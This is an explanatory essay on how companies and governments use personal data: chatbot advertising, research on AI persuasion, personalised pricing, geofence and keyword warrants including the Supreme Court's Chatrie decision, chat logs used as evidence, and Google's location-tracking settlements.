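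Advertisers may upload the email addresses and phone numbers as hashes, which are codes calculated from each address or number. The same input always produces the same code, so OpenAI can calculate the codes for its own users and compare them with the list. Hashing hides the addresses and numbers from someone who only glances at the file, but it can't hide matches from OpenAI, because the list is uploaded to find them.

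Advertisers can multiply their bids by between 0.1 and 10. OpenAI's example is to multiply the bid by five for people who have engaged with the brand before. If the tent shop did this, it would bid $20 instead of $4 for them. For someone with only a 0.25% chance of clicking, the shop's score per 1,000 views would rise from $10 to $50, enough to beat the meal-kit company. That person would see an ad for tents because of an earlier visit to the shop, although nothing in the chat suggested an interest in camping.

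OpenAI limits these lists in several ways. Advertisers must have collected the data themselves rather than bought it from brokers, whose audiences were often inaccurate. They may not upload data about matters such as health, religion, sexuality or financial distress. At least 25,000 users have to match before an advertiser can aim ads at a list or adjust bids for it, although a smaller list can still be used to exclude people. The minimum makes it much harder to aim an ad at one person, but it applies to the list, so a campaign that also specifies a location and a topic could reach far fewer than 25,000 people.

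### The European version

OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries in late August 2026. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and OpenAI advises advertisers not to use customer lists there. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that chooses ads by the current topic, general location and type of device. OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it uses anything more. People who decline will still see ads, chosen using only these signals.

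This version shows that a chatbot can carry ads without building an advertising profile of each user. A question about mattresses is already an unusually clear sign that somebody may buy one. The chat could still be extremely personal, and OpenAI's software has to read it to choose the ad, but a person's conversation in March would not affect the ads they saw in September.

### Meta AI and Gemini

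In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Somebody who chats with the assistant about hiking might see posts about trails and ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. People could not opt out and keep using the assistant, though they could still adjust their general ad preferences. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

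The policy covers spoken conversations with Meta AI as well as typed ones. Researchers have found little evidence that phones secretly record people to choose ads, but someone who talks to Meta AI about a tent and later sees an ad for one on Instagram could now be right to connect the two. An ad in ChatGPT appears below the conversation that probably prompted it, but an Instagram user may have no idea which of many signals led to an ad.

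Google's policy for the Gemini app is currently the strictest of the three. Kenney (2026), in *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*, quotes Google as saying that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads". Kenney also points to reported plans to put advertising in Gemini, so the policy may not last. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted in November 2024 that Google was already adding ads to another AI feature, AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results.

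Privacy International advised readers to be skeptical of OpenAI's lack of interest in ads at the time, and ChatGPT had ads fifteen months later. A company's current advertising policy is therefore poor evidence of how it will use the same stored conversations in a few years.

### Whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

In the tent example, the service made money by finding people who already wanted to camp, not by persuading anyone to take up camping. An AI system could also use a profile to decide what to say, and OpenAI's advertising tools have begun to move in this direction. Its November 2026 terms describe software that can tailor an ad to the context of the user's interaction, though advertisers may not configure it to reveal or imply access to private information about the user. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that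 speak for a business after someone clicks on its ad. OpenAI says advertisers see only the messages that users send them directly.

The best-known early study of this kind of persuasion is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted people by likes associated with high or low extraversion. In one experiment they advertised a beauty retailer to women in Britain, using some lively, sociable ads and some quieter ones with lines such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw ads that matched their likes bought about 50% more often than women who saw the other style.

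The ads reached about 3.1 million users but led to only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched groups had been equally large, a 50% difference would mean about 234 purchases against 156, so matching would have produced fewer than 80 extra sales. An advertiser might be pleased with this, because a second ad costs little to write, but it is weak evidence that a company can control people once it knows their personality.

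The design also has a serious weakness. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Facebook did not show the ads to random members of each group. Its delivery system, like the auction above, favoured people who were likely to respond, and it selected them separately for each ad. The lively ad and the quiet ad may therefore have reached different kinds of women even within the same group. Matz and colleagues replied that such differences were highly unlikely to explain their results. The differences may well not explain all of the results, but the experiment can't separate the effect of an ad's wording from the effect of Facebook's choice of audience.

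Language models have made it easier to run a proper randomised test, because they can write a different argument for every participant. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

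With the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent without the data. The widely reported figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time comes from this result. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.81 / 2.81, or 64%, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the data, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than the humans.

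Personalisation made almost no difference in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalisation added less than one point on average, far less than other changes such as extra training for persuasiveness and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

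The two studies used different scales, but that can't explain their disagreement. The 81% increase in odds found in the debates is roughly a third of a standard deviation, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error is wide, from 26% to 161%, or about 3 to 13 points, but even the lower figure is larger than Hackenburg and colleagues' result.

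The studies' results probably differ mostly because they made different comparisons. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 had over people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised AI, which isolates the effect of the data. In the debates, GPT-4 clearly beat the humans when it had the data, but did not clearly beat them without it. This suggests that the data helped, but the two results could still be close, and 900 people spread over many conditions are too few to measure the difference well.

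The setting may also matter. Salvi and colleagues gave both sides a position to defend in a timed debate, which left little chance to get to know an opponent. In an ordinary conversation, people explain what they think and why, and a chatbot can respond to that without a profile. If someone opposes a new railway because of the noise, the chatbot can address the noise, and knowing that the person is a 52-year-old graduate probably adds little.

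An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to a person's demographic and political details were persuasive, but on average no more persuasive than untailored ones.

I would not extend these results to everything an assistant knows. They mostly concern political opinions and a handful of ordinary personal facts.

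ChatGPT's memory may contain a person's plans, worries and previous arguments, and an inbox contains far more. A seller who knows that someone's boiler failed yesterday has an advantage over one who knows only their age. Still, the best-supported conclusion is that giving a capable chatbot basic personal details makes it only slightly more persuasive, if at all.

### Prices set from personal data

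A company that can predict how much somebody is willing to pay can also charge them accordingly. Suppose a product costs a shop $2, one customer would pay up to $10 for it, and another would pay up to $7. The most profitable single price is $7, which brings in a profit of $10. If the shop could charge each customer their maximum, its profit would be $13, and the first customer would pay $3 more. But if the second customer would pay only $4, the most profitable single price would be $10, and that customer would go without. Individual prices would then let them buy the product for $4.

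The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, calls it "surveillance pricing" when companies use personal data to set individual prices. In 2024 it ordered eight companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, to provide information about pricing tools that use such data. Its initial findings, *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study Indicates Wide Range of Personal Data Used to Set Individualized Consumer Prices* (2025), describe tools that can use a person's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements. The firms that supplied such tools had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing shops.

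The Commission's staff used invented examples to protect the companies' confidential information. In one, a retailer infers that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, but the parent may pay more. The findings cover what the tools can do and what data they can use, but not how many shoppers paid a different price because of their data or how large the difference was.

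Researchers who have looked for individual prices have often found little evidence of them. In a European Commission study of 160 shopping sites, published in 2018, testers saw different prices for identical products in only 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was below 1.6%. About three in five of the sites personalised the order in which they listed products, so steering people towards particular products was much more common than charging them individual prices. These figures are old, and pricing software has improved since.

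*Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) found much larger differences. Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, an American delivery service. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended the tests in the month the study was published. Different prices alone therefore don't show that a shop has profiled its customers, and researchers would also have to show that the prices vary with something the shop knows about them.

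In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra measured how much a company could increase its profit by using customer data to set prices. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a job site that charges employers to advertise vacancies, and first gave new customers random prices to see who would still subscribe. They then calculated a price for each employer from details it had entered when registering. This raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a whole were worse off, but more than 60% of them gained because their personalised price was lower. These customers were businesses, and the prices were based on facts they had disclosed, so the result is only a rough guide to what a shop could earn by inferring how much a private person will pay.

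## How police, courts and agencies obtain the records

Companies collect records to sell advertising or improve their maps, but police can demand the same records. Schmidt warned in 2009 that the authorities might obtain people's searches from Google. Police have since begun to use such records to find suspects, as well as to investigate people they already suspect. They can ask a company for data on everybody who was near a crime, or everybody who searched for the victim's address, and look for a suspect among them.

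A geofence warrant is a court order for data on every phone that was in a given area at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court of the United States, which ruled on the practice in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The Court described the number of crimes solved by this method as uncertain.

### The robbery and the three steps

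At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. He then drew a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but police could find out nothing more about him.

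On 14 June police obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History records. It covered everything within 150 metres of the credit union, an area of about seven hectares that included the church. The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had developed with law enforcement.

| Step | What Google supplied | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle, without names | 4:20–5:20 p.m. | 19 |
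| 2 | Positions inside and outside the circle, without names | 3:50–5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards. Police later recovered a matching gun and nearly $100,000 in cash, some of it in bands signed by the teller, and Chatrie confessed.

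The warrant gave the police almost no criteria for choosing whose data to request at each step. They first asked for further location data and account details for all 19 people, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Google, which earns money from personal data, was therefore the main check on how much of it the police received.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the location evidence. In 2022 the judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence anyway. American courts usually do this if the officers relied on the defective warrant in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. Two of three appeal judges decided that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google two hours of location data. The full Fourth Circuit reheard the case in *United States v. Chatrie*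 (2025), split seven to seven on that question, and upheld the conviction in a single sentence.

### Why the majority called it a search

The government argued that obtaining the data was not a search, first because two hours of movements was too little to matter, and second because Chatrie had chosen to share the data. The second argument rests on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a business. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in the 1970s, in cases about cheques held by a bank and numbers dialled on a landline.

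The Court had already refused to apply the third-party doctrine to cell phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's cell tower records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

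Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices in *Chatrie*, found that the reasons given in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. Its records were more precise and more frequent than the phone company's tower records, and they let police reconstruct anyone's past movements without deciding in advance whom to follow. Location History was also more personal, because users consulted and edited their histories much as they did their emails and calendars, while few phone customers know about tower records and fewer would ask to see them.

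Kagan replied to the two-hour argument by saying that police don't have to collect a certain amount before constitutional protection begins. In the Court's leading wiretap case, from 1967, the recordings totalled just 18 minutes. A short period also limits officers less than it seems to when they can choose it afterwards from a record of everything a person did.

The government damaged its own case at the hearing by conceding that following somebody's phone into a private home would "probably" be a search, even for two hours. It pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home, but police can't know where a phone went until they have looked at the data, so they couldn't use that distinction to decide beforehand whether they needed a warrant.

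The majority also rejected the argument about sharing. Google had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without Location History, and its prompts did not explain how often it recorded their location or that police might obtain the data. Kagan also reasoned more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone, from sending an email to uploading a photograph, requires a deliberate act and leaves data with a company. In her view, people do not give up their privacy from the government by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

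### The other opinions

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but would have based the decision on property. Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it, so he considered it one of Chatrie's "effects", a word in the Fourth Amendment that covers personal property. On this view, users still own data that Google holds, just as drivers still own cars they leave with a valet. Gorsuch also asked why following a phone for two hours is a search when an officer may follow its owner down the street for just as long.

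Under his approach, judges don't have to guess what level of privacy the public expects, but protection depends heavily on terms of service that the company writes. Google gave its users unusually extensive rights over their histories. Users of a weather app whose terms included no such rights might have a weaker claim.

Justice Samuel Alito, in the main dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips under a contract and uses the record to develop its business. Until the late 19th century, an order to produce such records was not a search of the client. He also applied *Carpenter*'s criteria and reached the opposite result, because the period was short, the circle centred on a public place and Location History was optional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on these points. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part arguing that the Court should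 not have decided the case.

Alito's best point is that police do not need a warrant for bank records, even though these can show which political groups people donate to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and it is hard to live without a bank card. The majority relied on the answer in *Carpenter*, that location records reveal far more than bank records and that phone users do not share their location with a company in the ordinary sense. Alito's examples weaken both parts of that answer, but they could equally be a reason to protect bank records better.

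He was also probably right that Chatrie will gain nothing from winning, since the good-faith rule still applies. His complaint that the case concerned an obsolete procedure is weaker. Google can no longer answer these warrants because it moved the records to users' phones, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps still collect locations. It gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep location data.

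### Whether police can write a valid geofence warrant

A search can be legal if the police have a proper warrant. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant must describe what the police may search. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant met those requirements.

The chance of finding the robber's data depends largely on what counts as the place searched. The government treated it as Google's database, which might well contain data from the robber's phone. Chatrie compared the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. If each user's record counts as a separate place, the chance that any given record is the robber's looks low. Even if the robber was certainly one of the 19 people, each had, on average, about a 5% chance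 of being him. If there was only a one-in-three chance that he had Location History turned on, the average falls below 2%.

Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government and argued that a geofence warrant can be valid if it is narrow enough in time and area. He thought the first step in *Chatrie* passed this test but called the second unclear. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, was sure that the second and third steps both failed, because officers could obtain more sensitive data without returning to a judge. Her objection suggests that police might remedy this by going back to the judge before each step to explain why they wanted data on those nine people, or those three. This would not resolve the objection that the first step lets police examine people only because they were nearby.

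Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had accepted that objection in 2024 and ruled that geofence warrants were general warrants, however carefully officers drafted them. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since urged the Fourth Circuit to find Chatrie's warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit was setting a date for argument in October 2026.

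Google no longer holds Location History, so a decision on phone companies' records may matter more in practice. In a "tower dump", police obtain data on every phone that connected to a mast at a given time. Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional*, describes *United States v. Spurlock* as the first such case in a federal appeals court since *Chatrie*. Crocker's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wants the court to ban these warrants, as does the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). *Chatrie* left in place the exception that lets police act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping.

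### Warrants for everyone who searched for a phrase

Police use keyword warrants to find out from a search company who looked for a particular name, address or phrase. In one Pennsylvania case, police investigating a rape suspected that the attacker had looked up the victim beforehand. Google found that someone had searched for her address hours before the attack, and the IP address led police to John Kurtz. He later confessed to that assault and four others, as TechSpot reported.

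Kurtz argued that his searches were private. In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction, but its seven justices reached no majority on this point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) explains that three found no constitutional right in search terms, and a fourth said she would agree if she had to decide. According to Kim, in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*, the three justices applied the third-party doctrine because they considered internet use voluntary, unlike carrying a phone.

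*Chatrie* has made that reasoning harder to defend, since the majority rejected a very similar argument about optional phone features. Searches can also be more revealing than locations, because people type worries they have told nobody. But Location History ran in the background, whereas people who type a query want Google to read it and respond. Alito wrote that search histories fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine" and that the ruling did not appear to change this. Other courts could reasonably rule either way until the Supreme Court takes such a case.

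Even if searches are private, a keyword warrant may be valid. An earlier Pennsylvania court had ruled that police had probable cause for the Kurtz warrant, according to Brookings' *Keyword search warrants and the Fourth Amendment*. In a 2023 case about a house fire that killed five members of a Denver family, Colorado's Supreme Court instead found the keyword warrant defective. It also found that people have a protected interest in their search histories, but it admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

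The wording of a keyword warrant largely determines how many innocent people it affects. Few strangers look up a private address in the hours before a crime there, though a delivery driver might. Broader phrases affect far more innocent people. After a series of bombings in Austin, Texas, in 2018, investigators tried to identify people who had searched for terms such as "pipe bomb". The great majority of people who search for that term after a bombing are presumably prompted by news coverage.

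### Chat records as evidence

People can be as frank with an AI assistant as with a search engine, and can tell it much more. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. The suspected administrator of child abuse sites had told an undercover agent about two things he had asked ChatGPT, one of which was what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government asked OpenAI for the account behind the prompts, though it seems to have identified the man mainly from personal details he had given the agent.

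This resembles a keyword warrant, but it concerned one person the agent was already talking to. A request to identify everyone who had asked ChatGPT about a certain poison would be far more intrusive, because it could expose novelists and frightened parents as well as a poisoner.

Prosecutors also use chats as evidence about suspects they have already found. That same month, they charged a man with starting a fire that later became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their complaint quoted him asking ChatGPT whether somebody is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. A guilty person might ask that to prepare an excuse, but an innocent person might ask it because they were worried about a cigarette. Like the AOL searches about killing a wife, chat logs show what somebody asked more clearly than why they asked it.

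OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives American police the contents of chats. *Chatrie* makes it more likely that the Constitution requires one too, because the majority treated emails and documents on a company's servers as private. But a warrant requirement doesn't make chats as confidential as conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. Claude was not his lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose such data to the authorities.

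Opponents in a civil lawsuit can obtain chats without a warrant. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, in case they showed ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's work. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep those of most users, including temporary chats, although these users had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after 26 September, but those already saved under the order remained in storage.

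The newspaper and other publishers then asked for a sample of users' conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample for chats that involved their articles. The court instead ordered the company to hand over all 20 million chats in the sample after removing identifying details, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. He considered the chats relevant even when they contained none of the publishers' work, because they could help OpenAI show that copying was rare.

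The court's safeguards were better than AOL's in 2006 because only lawyers and experts bound by a court order could see the chats. But Lermen and colleagues' test on Hacker News users showed that removing names protects long conversations only weakly, so the privacy of those 20 million conversations depends mostly on the recipients obeying the order.

### Buying location data instead

Government agencies can avoid warrants and subpoenas by buying data. A location broker pays app developers to include its code in their apps, or collects the positions that apps broadcast when they auction advertising space. The broker stores each position under the phone's advertising identifier instead of a name. An agency that buys access can draw a circle on a map, much like a geofence, then see where the phones recorded inside it are at night.

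Several American cases are well documented:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had bought location data from a broker called Venntel and used it to find undocumented immigrants. Records that the ACLU later obtained included about 113,654 location points from one area of the Southwest over three days in 2018, or 26 a minute.
- Motherboard, a technology news site, found in 2020 that the broker X-Mode collected locations from Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, and that its customers included American military contractors.
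- The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff had searched purchased data on phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Its lawyers did not think that *Carpenter* required a warrant.
- The Associated Press reported in 2022 that local police forces were using Fog Reveal, a search tool for purchased location data, sometimes for less than $10,000 a year.

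The purchased data does not always help investigators. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service tried Venntel's data in 2017 and 2018 and failed to locate any of their targets. Poor results may discourage agencies from using such data, but innocent people's phones can still appear in the searches they run.

Internal rules have not reliably prevented misuse. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when using purchased location data. According to the report, one employee had apparently used the data to track colleagues.

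The Federal Trade Commission has acted against some of the brokers. In January 2024 it announced an order banning X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship. In December it announced orders against Mobilewalla, which had collected data from advertising auctions, and Gravy Analytics, the owner of Venntel. The Commission said Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals from about a billion devices every day.

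The order against Gravy and Venntel restricts the use of sensitive location data, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Agencies had been buying Venntel's data for those same purposes. Each order binds only the companies it names, so an agency can look for another supplier.

It is unclear whether *Chatrie* covers purchases. Early in the opinion, Kagan wrote that police intrude on people's privacy "when they demand the information". An agency that buys data makes no demand, and it can argue that the Fourth Amendment should not stop it from buying what any hedge fund can. Later she described the search as happening when police "access" the data, which would include purchases. Including purchases fits her reasoning better, because a map of someone's visits to a psychiatrist is just as revealing when the government buys it.

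Consent could still affect whether obtaining someone's location data counts as a search. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle when people have "truly shared" their location, a question likely to arise with companies that ask users for permission to make money from that data. A court might decide that someone who agreed to the sale of their data has shared it in a way that Chatrie had not.

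Congress could settle the matter with a law. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to obtain a court order for such data, but the Senate did not vote on the bill. Montana adopted a similar restriction for its state and local authorities in 2025.

### The "nothing to hide" argument

Many people respond that they have nothing to hide. Schmidt's 2009 advice, that people who want to keep something secret perhaps shouldn't be doing it, is a blunt version of this. The legal scholar Daniel Solove set out a more careful version in a 2007 essay before criticising it. In that version, software scans huge numbers of records but people see very few of them, so an ordinary person loses almost no privacy, and in return everyone is somewhat safer from serious crime. *Chatrie* fits this description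 quite well, since most of the 19 people remained unnamed and police caught an armed robber.

Schneier replied to Schmidt that privacy protects innocent people too. He had argued in 2006 that someone who watches a person for long enough will find a reason to arrest, blackmail or just embarrass them. This argument is more convincing for a permanent record than for a record of one hour near a credit union, which is why the size of the database matters as well as the size of the request.

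Solove mainly objects that the argument treats privacy as hiding bad things. He thinks George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has had too much influence on the debate and that Franz Kafka's *The Trial* is a better guide. Kafka's hero discovers that officials have a case against him but can't find out what it is or what they know. The use of data can cause this sort of harm even when the data reveals nothing shameful. Officials may combine harmless facts to infer a sensitive one, for example that somebody who bought a book about cancer and then a wig has cancer. They may also reuse data for a purpose that the person it describes never agreed to, or draw a false conclusion that the person has no chance to correct.

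In January 2020 Google emailed Zachary McCoy, a cyclist in Gainesville, Florida, to say that police wanted data from his account, NBC News reported. He used the case number to find out that they were investigating a burglary at a house near his own. An exercise app had recorded him cycling past it three times in an hour, on his usual loop around the neighbourhood. McCoy was innocent, but his parents had to help pay for a lawyer before the police withdrew their request.

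His case shows that geofence warrants can harm innocent people. It does not show that they do more harm than good, because nobody has compared the number of people wrongly suspected with the number of crimes solved. People who say they have nothing to hide are also judging only their own risk. A person with a secure job and popular opinions may be right that the police will never bother them, but a journalist's source or an undocumented immigrant can't assume the same.

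### Whether surveillance changes what people read

Surveillance might also affect people whom the police never contact by making them afraid to look things up, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Researchers had an unusual chance to measure this effect in June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was obtaining data from Google and other large internet companies.

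In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the surveillance revelations of June 2013. The data covered 32 months. Visits fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. They had been rising before the revelations and tended to fall afterwards, and groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same pattern.

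Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied searches instead. They used Google Trends, which publishes the relative popularity of search terms, to follow 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get somebody into trouble with the American government or embarrass them in front of a friend. After June 2013, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent compared with the rest. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too.

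Both results are in the same direction, but the true effect is probably closer to the smaller one. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the later fall in Wikipedia traffic may have been a return to normal. Penney's counts also covered only the desktop site at a time when readers were switching to phones. His comparison articles partly correct for this, though readers may have switched sooner for some subjects than for others. Marthews and Tucker compared many more terms over the same months, which makes their estimate less sensitive to any one news story.

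Neither study followed individual people, so neither can show who stopped reading or searching, or why. Public debate suffers if a student gives up on an essay about al-Qaeda, but not if a would-be bomber gives up on finding instructions. The studies also measured the response to a scandal that led the news around the world. According to the Supreme Court, most of Google's users did not know about geofence warrants, so they could not have changed their habits in response.

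## Whether users have given permission, and what the law allows

Schmidt's remark began with a condition: "With your permission you give us more information about you, about your friends". Police and advertisers can use only what a company has stored or can work out, so it matters what users agreed to. One person's permission cannot cover their friends. The condition also applies to information that people give, whereas Schmidt went on to talk about what Google could work out for itself.

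### What "off" meant for Location History

Google let users pause Location History and promised on its help page, "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." An Associated Press investigation in August 2018, which appeared in CBS News' *Google Tracks Your Movements*, found that this was untrue. Google still saved a time-stamped position when somebody opened Google Maps, when an Android phone updated its weather forecast, and after some searches unrelated to location, such as one for chocolate chip cookies.

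AP tested several iPhones, and a Princeton researcher confirmed the findings on several Android phones. Gunes Acar, also at Princeton, carried a phone with Location History off and let the reporters map the locations Google still saved. The map showed his train journeys on two trips to New York and his visits to Chelsea Market and Central Park. The reporters left out the most frequent marker, his home address. Location data can reveal where somebody lives without being "accurate to the square foot", as the reporters described some of the saved positions. That accuracy is very unlikely, since a phone is typically off by several metres even under an open sky.

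Google stored these positions under a second setting, Web & App Activity, which records what people do on its sites and apps. The setting was on by default, and its name doesn't mention location. Google did disclose that this setting also stored location, in a message shown when someone paused Location History on its website. On the iPhone, Google told users only that its apps could no longer store location data "in Location History", which was true but misleading.

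Google told AP that its descriptions were clear. Three days after the story appeared, it changed the help page to say that the setting did not affect other location services. Fleishman (2018), in *After Google Gets Caught Tracking Users’ Locations Without Permission, It Makes Changes*, pointed out that Google did not change the feature itself.

### The settlements with the states

The AP story led to an investigation by state attorneys general. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison reaches historic settlement with Google over location-tracking practices* (2022). That was about a day and a half of Google's 2017 advertising revenue. The attorneys general concluded that Google had misled people since at least 2014 about what Location History covered, and about the existence of another setting,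 Web & App Activity, that also collected locations. The settlement required Google to show users more information whenever they switched a location setting on or off, publish a detailed page about the location data it collects, and limit how it used and stored some of that data.

Texas sued separately in 2022. The state's announcement, quoted by PPC Land, alleged that Google went on collecting locations "regardless of the settings users select". Texas also accused Google of recording some searches made in private "incognito" mode and of keeping facial recognition data without consent. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion and signed the agreement that October.

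The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google* (2025) says the Texas settlement was almost a billion dollars more than the 40 states had received. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Texas sum also covers claims about incognito searches and facial data. The payment also doesn't prove Texas's allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reported that Google had been winning in court. In January 2025 an appeals court had ruled that the company's ties to Texas were too weak for the state to sue it there over locations and searches. Google said the settlement resolved old claims about policies it had "long since changed".

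Google paid both settlements to states, not to the people whose phones it had tracked. In a separate class action over location data, Google agreed to pay $62 million to the users' lawyers and to outside organisations, and nothing to individual users. A divided appeals court upheld this settlement in August 2026 because it considered paying everyone "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

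### *Rodriguez v. Google*

The Web & App Activity switch led to a separate lawsuit. Many companies build Google's code into their apps to measure how people use them or to show ads, and the code sends data about that activity to Google. The lawsuit's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page for the people covered by the case, lists Uber, Venmo and Instagram among these apps. Users said the collection continued after they turned Web & App Activity off, although Google had told them it would stop.

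The court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of 98 million people who had turned the setting off at some point between July 2016 and September 2024. Their case is a better test of permission than most users' would be, because they had found the setting and used it to refuse.

In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded the users about $425 million. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) explains that the jurors had to find that users reasonably expected the data to be private and that Google's conduct was highly offensive. MLex reported that the jury awarded $247.2 million to Android users and $178.5 million to the other users, but did not find that Google had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". The users' lawyers had asked for $31 billion.

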